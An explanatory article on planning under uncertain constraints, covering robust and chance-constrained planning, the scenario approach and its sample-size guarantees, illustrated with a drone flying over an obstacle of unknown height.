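# Sample-based safety guarantees for planning under uncertain constraints

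## What does it mean for a planner's constraints to be uncertain?

Planning under uncertain constraints means choosing a course of action when the planner has only partial information about which states are safe. It arises in robotics, control engineering, operations research and finance. For example, a robot arm may have to work near shelves whose edges nobody has measured, and a self-driving car must keep clear of vehicles whose next moves it can only predict. The planner (a person or, more often, a program) represents its uncertainty with a probability distribution and must then decide how much of that uncertainty its plan should cover.

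### Plans, constraints and beliefs

A plan is a sequence of control actions and the states they produce, such as a drone's motor commands and the path it flies. A cost function c assigns each plan a number to minimize, such as energy or distance. A constraint is a condition that every state in the plan must meet. Some constraints are known exactly, such as the start, the goal and the physics of the vehicle. Others depend on an unknown constraint parameter θ. Each value of θ divides the states into a safe set S(θ) and an unsafe set. A function g measures how far a state x violates the constraint, and x is safe when g(x, θ) ≤ 0.

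The parameter θ can be one number or a long list. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) planned flights for a quadrotor carrying a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown extent. Their θ had seven entries, six for the obstacle and one for the limit on control effort, so an "unsafe state" could involve too much thrust as well as a collision.

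The planner's belief is its probability distribution over θ, given its prior and its data. If the data only rule out some values of θ, the planner updates its belief by removing those values and rescaling the rest so that the total probability is one. The belief need not describe anything random, since an obstacle has one height whether or not anyone has measured it. In *Decision making in an uncertain environment*, Campi and Calafiore allow the probability to be either the real frequency with which θ takes its values or only the relative importance that the designer attaches to different cases. On either interpretation, a claim that a plan is "95% safe" is relative to this distribution, and any errors in the distribution carry over to the claim.

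A belief about θ also divides the states into three groups. The guaranteed-safe states are the intersection of the safe sets S(θ) over all values of θ that remain possible, and the guaranteed-unsafe states are the intersection of the unsafe sets over the same values. The remaining states are possibly unsafe, meaning safe under some of those values and unsafe under others. As data rule out values of θ, the two guaranteed sets grow and the possibly unsafe set shrinks. For the quadrotor, one recorded flight was enough to show that squared control efforts up to 97.85 were guaranteed-safe, while those from 97.85 to 100 remained possibly unsafe.

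### A drone and an obstacle of unknown height

For a simpler example, suppose a drone must fly over an obstacle whose height θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre. It must choose one altitude x and hold it. Lower altitudes are better, but the drone collides if x is below θ. Here g(x, θ) = θ − x, so the safe set contains every altitude x ≥ θ.

Altitudes of 1 metre and above are guaranteed-safe. Those between 0 and 1 metre are possibly unsafe, and no altitude above the ground is guaranteed-unsafe, since the obstacle might be almost flat. Suppose a sensor shows that the obstacle is at least 0.3 metres tall. The belief becomes uniform between 0.3 and 1 metre, and every altitude below 0.3 metres becomes guaranteed-unsafe.

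The risk of a plan, or its violation probability V, is the probability that the plan violates a constraint freshly drawn from the distribution. For the drone before the sensor reading,

V(x) = Pr(θ > x) = 1 − x, for x between 0 and 1,

and V(x) = 0 for anything higher. An altitude of 0.9 metres has a risk of 0.1. The reading changes these figures. Flying at 0.65 metres had a risk of 0.35 before it and has a risk of 0.35/0.7 = 0.5 after it, although neither the drone nor the obstacle has moved.

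Risk is a property of the whole plan, and a planner cannot calculate it from the risk of each state separately. Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, give the example of a square obstacle whose location depends on a fair coin flip. If the two possible locations do not overlap, every point in either one has probability one half of being unsafe. A path that crosses only one location has a risk of one half, however many points it touches there, while a path that crosses both is certain to collide.

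V also does not measure how bad a violation is. A drone that clips the top centimetre of the obstacle counts the same as one that flies into the middle of it. Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty*, address this by also limiting the average size of the violation over the worst cases, which is stricter than limiting V alone.

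### Uncertain constraints are not noisy motion

Uncertainty may lie in the robot's own motion or in the obstacles around it. In *Learn-To-Propagate*, Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues (2026) treat the obstacles as known, but a new random disturbance pushes the robot at every time step, so they limit the probability of being inside an obstacle at each step separately. In the car problem of Ren and colleagues, the planner's own car moves exactly as commanded, but the planner doesn't know whether the other vehicles will go straight on or turn.

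The two kinds of uncertainty accumulate differently. If the drone flies at 0.9 metres and takes ten time steps to cross, the risk of the crossing is 0.1 because the obstacle's height is unknown but fixed. The risk would still be 0.1 if the crossing took a thousand steps at the same height. If gusts of wind instead give the drone an independent 0.1 chance of dipping into the obstacle at each step, the risk over ten steps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Axelrod and colleagues prove a general version of the fixed case. Their bound on the probability of collision depends only on whether the space the trajectory sweeps out touches regions that probably contain the obstacles, not on the trajectory's length.

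A safe crossing is also more informative when the constraint is fixed but unknown than when conditions vary randomly. If a drone crosses once at 0.9 metres without contact, then θ is at most 0.9 and the drone can repeat the crossing at no risk. A safe flight through random gusts doesn't guarantee that the next flight will be safe.

This distinction is more a modelling choice than a mathematical one, though. A designer can let θ stand for an entire history of disturbances and treat each history as one possible constraint. In *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) do this, using the same method for an example with fixed but unknown system coefficients and another with a known system and an unknown disturbance sequence. In practice, planners that sample uncertain obstacles have mostly kept the robot's own motion deterministic, a limitation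 that Figueiredo and colleagues point out.

### Four ways to respond

The most cautious response is a robust plan, which satisfies every constraint the planner considers possible:

minimise c(x) subject to x ∈ S(θ) for every possible θ.

For the drone, the answer is x = 1, where the risk is zero and going any higher would be wasteful. Robust optimisation takes this approach. The designer specifies a set of values for the unknown data and requires the constraints to hold for all of them. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) traces the first published study to Soyster in 1973.

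Often no robust plan exists. Such a plan must stay within the guaranteed-safe states from start to goal, and Chou and colleagues observe that these states can form a tiny region or several disconnected ones. Their example is an arm in a cluttered home, where a new trajectory could be guaranteed safe only if earlier demonstrations had touched every one of the many constraints. The drone has the same problem if it must fly under a ceiling at 0.8 metres. No altitude is then safe for every θ, although flying at 0.8 metres succeeds four times in five.

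Even where a robust plan exists, it can be overly cautious because it ignores how probable the different values of θ are. If the obstacle had a 99% chance of being under 1 metre and a 1% chance of being anything up to 20 metres, the robust altitude would be 20 metres. A robust plan can also be hard to compute, because a continuous θ produces infinitely many constraints, and the resulting problem can be hard to solve even if it is convex for each single value of θ. (A problem is convex when the function being minimised is bowl-shaped and any weighted average of two permitted plans is also permitted; standard software solves most such problems quickly.) Campi and colleagues write that "though convex is easy, robust convex is difficult". This describes the general case, and many well-chosen uncertainty sets do lead to tractable problems. Infeasibility is harder to overcome, because a faster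 solver doesn't help when no robust plan exists.

A chance constraint relaxes the demand. The designer names a risk level ε, the largest risk acceptable, and asks for the cheapest plan that respects it:

minimise c(x) subject to V(x) ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.05 the drone flies at 0.95 metres, and with the 20-metre tail and ε = 0.01 it flies at 1 metre instead of 20. As ε shrinks towards zero, the requirement approaches the robust one. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes chance constraints as a compromise for cases where enforcing every constraint would be too costly or impossible. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds formulated the first such program to schedule heating-oil production under uncertain weather and demand (*Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, 1958). Charnes and Cooper followed with *Chance-Constrained Programming* in 1959.

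Chance constraints are harder to handle than the drone example suggests. Geng and Xie (2019) separate two difficulties in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*. One is checking whether a plan satisfies the constraint. Computing V means adding up the belief over every θ that the plan violates. For the drone this is a subtraction, but for a θ with many entries it is an integral in many dimensions. One of the mazes that Chou and colleagues used had 30 unknown numbers, and a grid with ten values for each would have 10³⁰ points. Simulation avoids the grid, but when ε is small the planner has to run many trials to see some failures.

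The other difficulty is searching for the best plan, and here a small case shows what goes wrong. Let y be the drone's sideways position. With probability 0.1 the constraint is y ≥ 1, with probability 0.1 it is y ≤ −1, and otherwise y is free. Each possible constraint is as simple as constraints get. At ε = 0.1 both y = 1 and y = −1 are acceptable, since each breaks only one of the two. But y = 0, halfway between them, breaks both and has a risk of 0.2. The acceptable positions form two separate pieces, so the problem is no longer convex, and a search that improves a plan by small steps can get stuck in the more expensive piece. (A robust plan does not exist here at all.)

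Geng and Xie report that chance-constrained optimisation is strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even guarantee an objective value within a fixed factor of the best. They find only one case where the acceptable plans form a convex set and the probability of meeting the constraint is easy to compute, a single linear constraint with Gaussian coefficients. There the chance constraint becomes a safety margin of a fixed number of standard deviations, about 1.645 for ε = 0.05. If the obstacle's height were Gaussian with a mean of 0.5 metres and a standard deviation of 0.1, the drone would fly at about 0.665 metres. Small departures from this case can remove one of these properties. Nemirovski and Shapiro give an example with coefficients uniform in a box, where the acceptable plans still form a convex set but the probability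 is hard to compute accurately.

Sampling sidesteps the integral. The planner draws N values θ₁, …, θ_N independently from the distribution. Each value is a scenario, and so one possible constraint. It then solves the scenario program:

minimise c(x) subject to x ∈ S(θᵢ) for i = 1, …, N.

The sampled problem is an ordinary problem with a finite list of constraints. The planner does not need a formula for the distribution, as long as it can draw samples from it. Infeasibility can return in a milder form, since a single sampled height above 0.8 metres leaves the drone under the ceiling without a plan.

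People had long used samples of constraints as a rule of thumb. In *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006) and a companion paper of 2005, Calafiore and Campi added a guarantee by giving an explicit number of samples that keeps the risk of the resulting plan below a chosen level. The guarantee involves two probabilities. The risk level ε limits V, the probability that the finished plan violates a new constraint. The confidence parameter β is needed because the plan depends on which sample is drawn, and an unlucky draw can give a bad plan, so V ≤ ε is guaranteed only with probability at least 1 − β over the draw.

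The remaining response is to be optimistic and avoid only known hazards. *FLAP* (2026), a work on navigation without a prior map, describes the optimistic principle as treating all unknown space as free, which takes little computation and encourages exploration but can lead the vehicle into obstacles. The version that Chou and colleagues used for comparison avoids only guaranteed-unsafe states and replans whenever it violates a constraint. This makes it a policy, a rule that maps what the planner has observed so far to its next action, whereas a plan fixes the actions in advance. A pessimistic policy treats a state as unsafe until the data show otherwise, and it usually fails by getting stuck. *FLAP* notes that in clutter, a vehicle that relies only on space it has already seen can trap itself in a dead end. An optimistic policy rarely gets stuck in this way, but it can violate one constraint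 after another as it learns, so its cumulative violation, the total over all its attempts, is a better measure of it than the risk of any single plan.

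## How can a plan that passes every sampled constraint still fail?

A scenario program enforces only the N constraints in its sample, and the real constraint is rarely one of them. The plan fails if it does something that all the sampled constraints allow but the real one forbids.

### The drone and the tallest sampled obstacle

In the drone example, the obstacle's height is uniform between 0 and 1 metre. Suppose the planner draws five heights: 0.31, 0.62, 0.08, 0.87 and 0.45 metres. The lowest altitude that clears all five is 0.87 metres. This plan passes every sampled constraint, but its risk is 0.13, the probability that the real obstacle is taller than 0.87 metres.

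With N samples the plan is always the highest sampled height. Its risk exceeds ε exactly when all N heights fall below 1 − ε. Each height does so with probability 1 − ε, and the draws are independent, so

Pr(V > ε) = (1 − ε)^N.

With 20 samples, the risk exceeds 10% in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of sample sets. The real obstacle's height is one more draw from the same distribution, so each of the N + 1 heights is equally likely to be the tallest. The drone hits the real obstacle only if that obstacle is the tallest, so the average risk is 1/(N + 1), or 4.8% for N = 20. Both results hold for any continuous distribution of heights. *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti) proves an exact formula for a class of convex problems, and the first result is its one-variable case.

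The risk never reaches zero, and it varies from one sample to the next. Twenty draws could all land below half a metre, which would leave the drone with a risk above 50%. The chance of this is about one in a million, but Campi and Calafiore note that such a bad sample remains possible no matter how large N is.

### A hazard that the sample misses

Now suppose a robot can take a short route or a long one. The short route is blocked under 4% of the possible constraints and the long one under none. The planner takes the short route whenever no sample blocks it, which happens with probability 0.96^N. (Berger and Jungers (2025), in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, picture a similar pair of routes.)

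| Samples N | Drone: average risk | Drone: chance that risk exceeds 10% | Robot: chance of taking the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 35% | 66% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 12% | 44% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 13% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.003% | 1.7% |

More samples tend to lower the drone's risk gradually, because the highest sampled height gets closer to 1 metre. The robot's risk is either 4% or zero, and more samples only make the 4% risk less likely. If 100 samples miss the blockage, the plan is as dangerous as one based on 20 samples that miss it.

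If the short route is blocked with probability p, the average risk of the robot's plan is p(1 − p)^N. This is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), which is about 4.8% for 20 samples. More common hazards usually appear in the sample, and rarer ones add little risk even when the sample misses them.

Sampling can also make the plan too cautious. A designer who tolerates a 5% risk would accept the short route, but with 100 samples the planner rejects it 98% of the time.

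### Testing a plan and choosing one

Suppose someone chooses a plan first, then draws 100 constraints and finds that the plan violates none. A plan with risk ε would pass this test with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when ε is about 3%. So the tester can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3%. The argument works for any plan and any kind of constraint.

A scenario program draws the sample first and then chooses only among plans that satisfy it. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate routes, each with a 10% risk of violating a randomly sampled constraint. On average, about 122 of them pass 20 samples, and the optimiser picks the one with the best objective value. That route still has a 10% risk, and it would fail at least one of 20 new samples 88% of the time.

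The number of samples needed to account for this selection depends on how many risky candidates could pass by chance. For a single plan with a risk of 10%, 29 samples bring the chance of passing below 5%. For 1,000 such plans, adding up their chances of passing shows that 94 samples keep the probability that any of them passes below 5%. For a million plans, 160 samples are enough. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans, but this method doesn't work when the plans form a continuum.

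The drone can choose from a continuum of altitudes after the sample is drawn, but this doesn't weaken its guarantee. An altitude below 0.9 metres can pass the sample only if 0.9 metres passes too, so the chance that any of these riskier altitudes passes is no greater than the chance that 0.9 metres does. The drone's formula, (1 − ε)^N, is therefore the same as for a plan chosen in advance. Problems with more decision variables usually lack such a simple ordering. Campi and Calafiore observe that some structure is needed to infer anything about the other constraints from satisfying the sampled ones, and they rely on convexity.

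The same issue arises in *MatterDoor* (2025), where a generative model produces 100 guesses at the parts of a scene that a robot cannot see, including where its target is. The planner looks for a path that avoids collisions and reaches the target in as many of these guesses as possible. The chosen path will tend to succeed more often on these guesses than on 100 new ones from the same model, because the planner selected it for doing well on the first set.

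Campi and Calafiore's remedy is to test the finished plan on a fresh batch of constraints. By their formula, estimating the risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 fresh samples. This is often practical because the computer only has to check one plan, not search for the best. But if the plan fails and the planner uses the same batch to choose a replacement, that batch can't also serve as the replacement's test, because the choice of plan now depends on it.

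### Why the best plan sits on the edge

Among the plans that satisfy every sampled constraint, the optimiser looks for the one with the best objective value. If a plan has room to spare against every sampled constraint, a small step that improves the objective still satisfies them all. The optimiser keeps taking such steps until a sampled constraint blocks it or no step improves the objective. The drone ends up level with the top of the tallest sampled obstacle and would hit any taller one.

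*Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) illustrates this with a circle. Each possible constraint is a straight line that touches the circle, and the plan is a point that must stay on the circle's side of the line, so a robust plan lies inside the circle. Five sampled lines leave a larger region with corners outside the circle, and the optimiser picks one of these corners. The plan in the illustration satisfies all five lines but has a risk of 20%. Evenly spaced lines would give exactly this figure, because each corner of the resulting pentagon violates every line that touches the circle between the two sampled lines that meet there, which is a fifth of all possible lines.

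The proposed remedy is to keep a margin from each sampled constraint. For the evenly spaced pentagon, moving every line inwards by about 19% of the circle's radius brings all the corners inside the circle and reduces the risk to zero. A smaller margin helps too. If the drone flies 5 centimetres above the highest of 20 sampled heights, the chance that its risk exceeds 10% drops from 12% to about 4%.

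A plan that only just meets a constraint can be fragile even without any sampling. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, examined PILOT4, a standard test problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Its reported optimum meets one of the constraints with exact equality. When they changed that constraint's uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.1%, the same solution violated the constraint in half of 1,000 trials, as one would expect of a solution on the boundary when errors in either direction are equally likely. The average violation was 125% of the value the constraint required. At this level of uncertainty, robust solutions, which keep a margin from the boundary, worsened the objective by less than 1% in every problem in the book's test collection.

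### The comparison with overfitting

A plan can overfit its sampled constraints, much as a machine learning model can match its training data closely but predict new data poorly. A scenario plan satisfies every sampled constraint by construction, so its lack of violations on those constraints cannot measure its risk of violating a newly drawn one.

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem in a planner for robots that cannot observe their full surroundings. The planner estimates a policy's value by its average reward over K scenarios, each of which fixes the starting state and all later chance events. A large policy can tailor its decisions to those K scenarios, so the sampled average can overstate its true value. The planner therefore maximises the average reward minus λ|π|, where |π| is the number of decision points in the policy and λ is the penalty for each. This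 penalty follows from the paper's bound on the overstatement, in which the main error term grows with |π| and shrinks with K.

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) studies planners that learn a model of their environment from data and then find the best policy for that model. Such a policy can exploit the model's errors. In small random environments with ten states, planners did better when they gave less weight to distant rewards than the true task did, and the best weight rose as the model received more data. The paper's error bound grows with the logarithm of the number of policies considered, like the count for the 1,000 routes.

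The analogy with overfitting is imperfect because a statistical model can overfit to errors in its data, whereas the planner considers every sampled constraint possible. A scenario plan fails when it violates a constraint missing from the sample.

### A small risk can still mean great harm

V does not measure the size of a violation, so plans with the same risk can cause very different amounts of harm. Under the uniform belief, a drone at 0.99 metres has a 1% risk of collision, and when it collides it is too low by half a centimetre on average. Under the belief with the 20-metre tail, if the 1% in the tail is spread evenly between 1 and 20 metres, a drone at 1 metre also has a 1% risk, but when it collides it is too low by 9.5 metres on average. A sample of 100 heights from this belief has a 37% chance of containing none above 1 metre.

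Kanamori and Takeda (2010), in *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty*, worked out when a small risk does limit the worst violation. If the constraint changes gradually with θ, a plan that badly violates it at one value of θ must also violate it at nearby values, which together have some probability. A plan with very little risk therefore cannot have a very large violation. The limit weakens as θ gains more entries, because a small neighbourhood then has much less probability.

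One example has ten decision variables and a constraint function that can vary by at most 2 over all values of θ. With 20 uncertain numbers, 2,083 samples guarantee with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 0.9% and the worst violation at most 0.96. Increasing the number of samples to 18,779 cuts the bound on the risk to 0.1%, but the bound on the worst violation only falls to 0.83. With three uncertain numbers, the same increase roughly halves the bound on the worst violation, from 0.28 to 0.14. These are upper limits, and the actual violations may be smaller.

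A designer who cares about the severity of violations can use the stricter limit of Ren and colleagues, which applies to the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of g(x, θ) over the worst fraction ε of cases, with clearance counting as negative. At ε = 0.01, requiring CVaR ≤ 0 moves the drone from 0.99 to 0.995 metres under the uniform belief and from 1 to 10.5 metres under the belief with the tail. For Gaussian uncertainty, by their formulas, the requirement widens the safety margin from 1.645 to about 2.06 standard deviations at ε = 0.05. Using CVaR can also make the problem easier to solve. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) adopts it partly because it keeps the problem convex where a chance constraint might not.

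In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for outcomes that range from mild to severe. V is the right quantity to limit if any contact would destroy the drone. But if a light touch only scratches a propeller guard, two plans with the same V can differ greatly in the damage they are likely to cause.

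## How many samples keep the risk of an unsampled violation low?

For convex problems, the required number of samples depends on the risk level ε, the confidence parameter β and the number d of decision variables (the quantities the planner chooses). The drone has one decision variable, its altitude. Neither the shape of the belief nor the number of entries in θ affects the sample size.

### The convex scenario program

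In a convex scenario program, the plan x is a list of d numbers chosen to minimise c(x) subject to g(x, θᵢ) ≤ 0 for each of the N sampled values of θ. The cost c must be convex and, for every value of θ, the plans that satisfy the constraint must form a convex set. The N values must be drawn independently from the distribution that defines the risk. The basic theory also assumes that, for every possible sample, at least one plan satisfies all the sampled constraints and exactly one such plan has the lowest cost.

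Some of these conditions are easy to meet. If several plans tie for the lowest cost, Campi and Garatti choose the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, and their result still holds. If the cost depends on θ, the planner can minimise an extra variable t and require the cost to be at most t in every scenario, which raises d by one. A scenario can also include many requirements, such as staying clear of twenty obstacles at each of fifty time steps. The planner combines these into one constraint by setting g to the largest of the individual violations.

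Convexity is harder to ensure. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of the two paths may go through the obstacle.

### Why the average risk is at most d/(N + 1)

A support scenario is a sampled constraint whose removal would change the plan. The drone's plan has one, the tallest sampled obstacle. A convex program with d variables has at most d support scenarios, no matter how many constraints it has.

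This follows from Helly's theorem, which says that if a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no point common to all of them, then some d + 1 or fewer of the sets have no point in common. Take the N sets of plans that the sampled constraints permit, and add the set of all plans with a lower objective value than the optimal plan. No plan belongs to all of these sets, since it would satisfy every sampled constraint and be better than the optimum. So some d + 1 or fewer of the sets have no plan in common. The set of better plans must be among them, because the optimal plan belongs to all the others. The rest correspond to at most d sampled constraints, which together rule out every better plan, so the planner could delete any other sampled constraint without changing the plan.

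The limit on support scenarios leads to a limit on the average risk. Suppose the planner draws N + 1 scenarios, sets one aside, plans with the other N, and then checks the plan against the one it set aside. If the plan passes, restoring the missing constraint would change nothing, so that constraint is not a support scenario of the full set. If the plan fails, restoring the constraint would force a different plan, so it is one. The check therefore fails only when the planner has set aside one of the full set's support scenarios, and there are at most d of these among N + 1 equally likely choices. The scenario set aside is a fresh draw as far as the plan is concerned, so the probability of failure is the average risk:

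E[V] ≤ d/(N + 1).

Calafiore and Campi proved this bound in *Uncertain convex programs* (2004). For the drone, it gives 1/(N + 1), which is exact. With ten decision variables, 999 samples keep the average risk at or below 1%.

If a team draws one sample, makes one plan and uses it once, the relevant figure is the average, because it is the overall probability of a violation when both the sample and the real constraint are drawn at random. If the team will use the same plan thousands of times, the concern is instead that an unlucky sample would give every use the same high risk.

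Calafiore and Campi first used Markov's inequality to bound the probability that the risk exceeds ε. Since the risk is never negative and averages at most d/(N + 1), this probability is at most d/(ε(N + 1)). Keeping that bound at or below β takes N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 samples. For d = 1, ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, this is 9,999,999 samples, while the formula for the drone requires only 132. Markov's inequality requires so many because it uses only the average risk. It allows for a risk that is usually zero and occasionally just above ε, but the risk of a scenario plan doesn't behave like that.

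### The 2008 theorem

In 2008 Campi and Garatti proved that, for every convex scenario program that meets the assumptions,

Pr(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With d = 1 only the first term remains, which is the drone's formula, (1 − ε)^N.

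The bound is an equality when the program has exactly d support scenarios with probability one, for every sample size of at least d. Campi and Garatti call such problems fully supported. One of their examples fits the narrowest strip, measured vertically, around 1,650 random points in the plane. The strip has three decision variables (slope, position and half-width), and three points always determine it. The theorem therefore gives the exact probability, about 10⁻⁵, that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution. Fitting the smallest circle also involves three variables, but two points at opposite ends of a diameter are sometimes enough to fix the circle, so 10⁻⁵ is only an upper limit. In general, having fewer than d support scenarios can only reduce the risk below the bound.

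For fully supported problems, the theorem gives the whole distribution of the risk, Beta(d, N − d + 1), which is also the distribution of the d-th smallest of N numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For the drone, the risk is the gap between the tallest sampled height and 1 metre, which is the smallest of N such gaps. The mean of the Beta distribution is d/(N + 1), so the leave-one-out bound is also exact for these problems. With d = 10 and N = 643, the mean is about 1.6% and the standard deviation about 0.5%. A risk of 5% is seven standard deviations above the mean, and the probability that the risk is at least this high is less than one in a million.

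An older bound, which Calafiore and Campi published in 2006, adds up the chances that each risky plan passes the sample, as for the 1,000 routes. Convexity makes this possible even when the plans form a continuum. At most d scenarios determine the plan, so the N scenarios can produce at most C(N, d) different plans, one for each choice of d scenarios. A plan with a risk above ε passes the remaining N − d scenarios with probability below (1 − ε)^(N−d). Adding these up gives

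Pr(V > ε) ≤ C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d).

The older bound is valid but loose, because it adds events that cannot happen at the same time. For the strip around 1,650 points, it gives an upper limit of 48.4 on a probability, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. With ten variables, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁵, the older bound needs 1,344 samples and the 2008 theorem needs 581.

### How the proof works

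For fully supported problems, the proof starts with plans made from only d scenarios. Let F be the distribution of such a plan's risk. If we draw m scenarios, where m is at least d, exactly d of them are support scenarios, and by symmetry every group of d is equally likely to be the support group. The first d scenarios are therefore the support scenarios with probability 1/C(m, d).

There is a second way to calculate the same probability. The first d scenarios are the support scenarios exactly when the plan made from them satisfies the other m − d. If that plan has risk α, this happens with probability (1 − α)^(m−d). Averaging over α and equating the two answers gives

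∫ (1 − α)^(m−d) dF(α) = 1/C(m, d), for every m ≥ d.

These equations determine every moment of 1 − α, and because 1 − α lies between 0 and 1, its moments determine its distribution. The solution is F(α) = α^d. The calculation uses no details of the particular problem, so strips, altitudes and every other fully supported problem share this distribution.

To return to N scenarios, Campi and Garatti add up the C(N, d) possible groups of support scenarios. These cases don't overlap, so the sum involves no waste:

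Pr(V > ε) = C(N, d) ∫ (1 − α)^(N−d) d α^(d−1) dα, with α running from ε to 1.

Repeated integration by parts turns this integral into the binomial sum. When d = 1, the integral is N ∫_ε^1 (1 − α)^(N−1) dα, which equals (1 − ε)^N.

Other convex problems may have fewer than d support scenarios, and the symmetry argument then fails. Campi and Garatti replace the plan with a ball centred on it, and enlarge the ball until it touches enough constraints to give d support scenarios. The ball violates every constraint that the plan violates, so an upper bound on the ball's risk also applies to the plan. Other cases need separate treatment, such as a sample that contains the same constraint twice. Removing just one copy then leaves the plan unchanged, even though the constraint affects it. The proof shifts every constraint by a small random amount, which removes such coincidences, and then lets the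 shifts shrink to zero.

### Why a tiny β is cheap and a tiny ε is not

To see how ε and β differ, suppose a million teams each draw their own 643 scenarios for a problem with ten variables, with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶. On average, at most one team gets a plan whose risk exceeds 5%. The other teams' plans may still fail, but each with probability 5% or less.

To find the sample size, the planner increases N until the binomial sum falls below β. There is also an explicit rule,

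N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

which asks for somewhat more samples than the theorem requires. Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, derives a slightly sharper version, with d − 1 in place of d, from Chernoff's standard inequality for binomial tails.

| Decision variables d | Risk level ε | Confidence parameter β | Samples by the 2008 theorem | Samples by the explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
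| 1 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 132 | 297 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹² | 263 | 573 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,375 | 2,964 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | 643 | 953 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 10⁻¹² | 985 | 1,506 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 10⁻⁶ | 6,531 | 9,527 |

Making β a million times smaller takes 131 extra samples with one variable and 342 with ten, whereas making ε only ten times smaller multiplies the sample size by about ten. In the explicit rule, β appears inside a logarithm, while the whole expression is divided by ε. The effect of β is logarithmic because each extra scenario gives a risky plan another chance to fail, so the probability that it survives shrinks by a constant factor with every draw. For the drone at ε = 0.1, 22 more samples make β ten times smaller. A hazard with probability ε turns up once in 1/ε draws on average, so a much smaller sample will probably miss it. Reducing the drone's risk to one in a million with β = 10⁻⁶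 would take about 13.8 million sampled heights.

This is why Campi and Calafiore say that β matters little in practice, and suggest values such as 10⁻¹⁰ or even 10⁻²⁰. Their early rule was much more demanding in its dependence on d, which it multiplied by (2/ε) ln(2/ε). For ε = 0.01, β = 0.0001 and ten variables, it required 12,459 samples, while the 2008 theorem requires 2,611.

The choice of formula matters most when computation time is short. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) certifies a learned control policy for a simulated drone race, and must keep the number of samples small enough for computation during flight. One of its scenario programs has a single variable, a limit on how far a trajectory strays when its starting point changes slightly. The paper sets ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the smallest values that fitted its computing budget. The explicit rule then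 gives 158 samples, while the 2008 theorem needs 66 for the same ε and β. With all 158 samples and the same β, the 2008 theorem would have supported a risk level of about 4.3% for this program.

A plan's risk can be far below the guaranteed limit of 10%. With 132 samples, the drone flies at 0.992 metres on average, where its risk is 0.75%, although the chance constraint would allow it to fly at 0.9 metres. Most of the extra height is needed to be nearly certain that the sample was not misleading.

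### Plans with many variables

Having many decision variables raises the required number of samples more than a small β does. A trajectory with 40 time steps and three control inputs per step has 120 variables. At ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, planning it requires about 3,560 samples by the theorem and 5,353 by the explicit rule.

The number of variables is often much larger than the number of constraints that can determine the plan. Grammatico (2016) derives smaller limits on the number of support scenarios for constraints with certain structures, and the planner can use these limits in place of d. For example, if the uncertain constraint involves only two of the 120 variables, the planner can apply Helly's argument to those two alone and draw fewer samples.

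Software can also count the support scenarios once it has solved the problem. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolbox that does this for linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs, three standard classes of convex problem. The toolbox first solves the problem with all N constraints. It then selects the constraints with non-zero multipliers (a multiplier measures how much the cost would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly) and checks that these alone give the same optimal cost. Finally, it tries deleting each one in turn and keeps only those whose deletion changes that cost.

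One of the toolbox's twelve test problems is a robot navigation task with 118 variables and 500 samples. The 2008 theorem, with d = 118 and β = 10⁻⁶, limits the risk only to about 33%. The toolbox's bound is 4.0%, because it uses the number of support scenarios found after planning, and the solution had only one. The bound was weaker, at 45%, for a power-dispatch problem with 120 variables and 150 samples, which had 34 scenarios in its support list. The calculation for the robot task took 1.6 seconds on a desktop computer, while another problem, with only 12 variables but 3,127 samples, took 21 minutes.

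### When a sample permits no plan

Sources disagree about whether the binomial sum should stop at i = d − 1 or at i = d. The difference comes from samples that no plan can satisfy. Campi and Garatti assume in their main theorem that such samples never occur, and their sum stops at d − 1. They also remarked that the same formula would hold when such samples can occur, but Calafiore showed that it doesn't.

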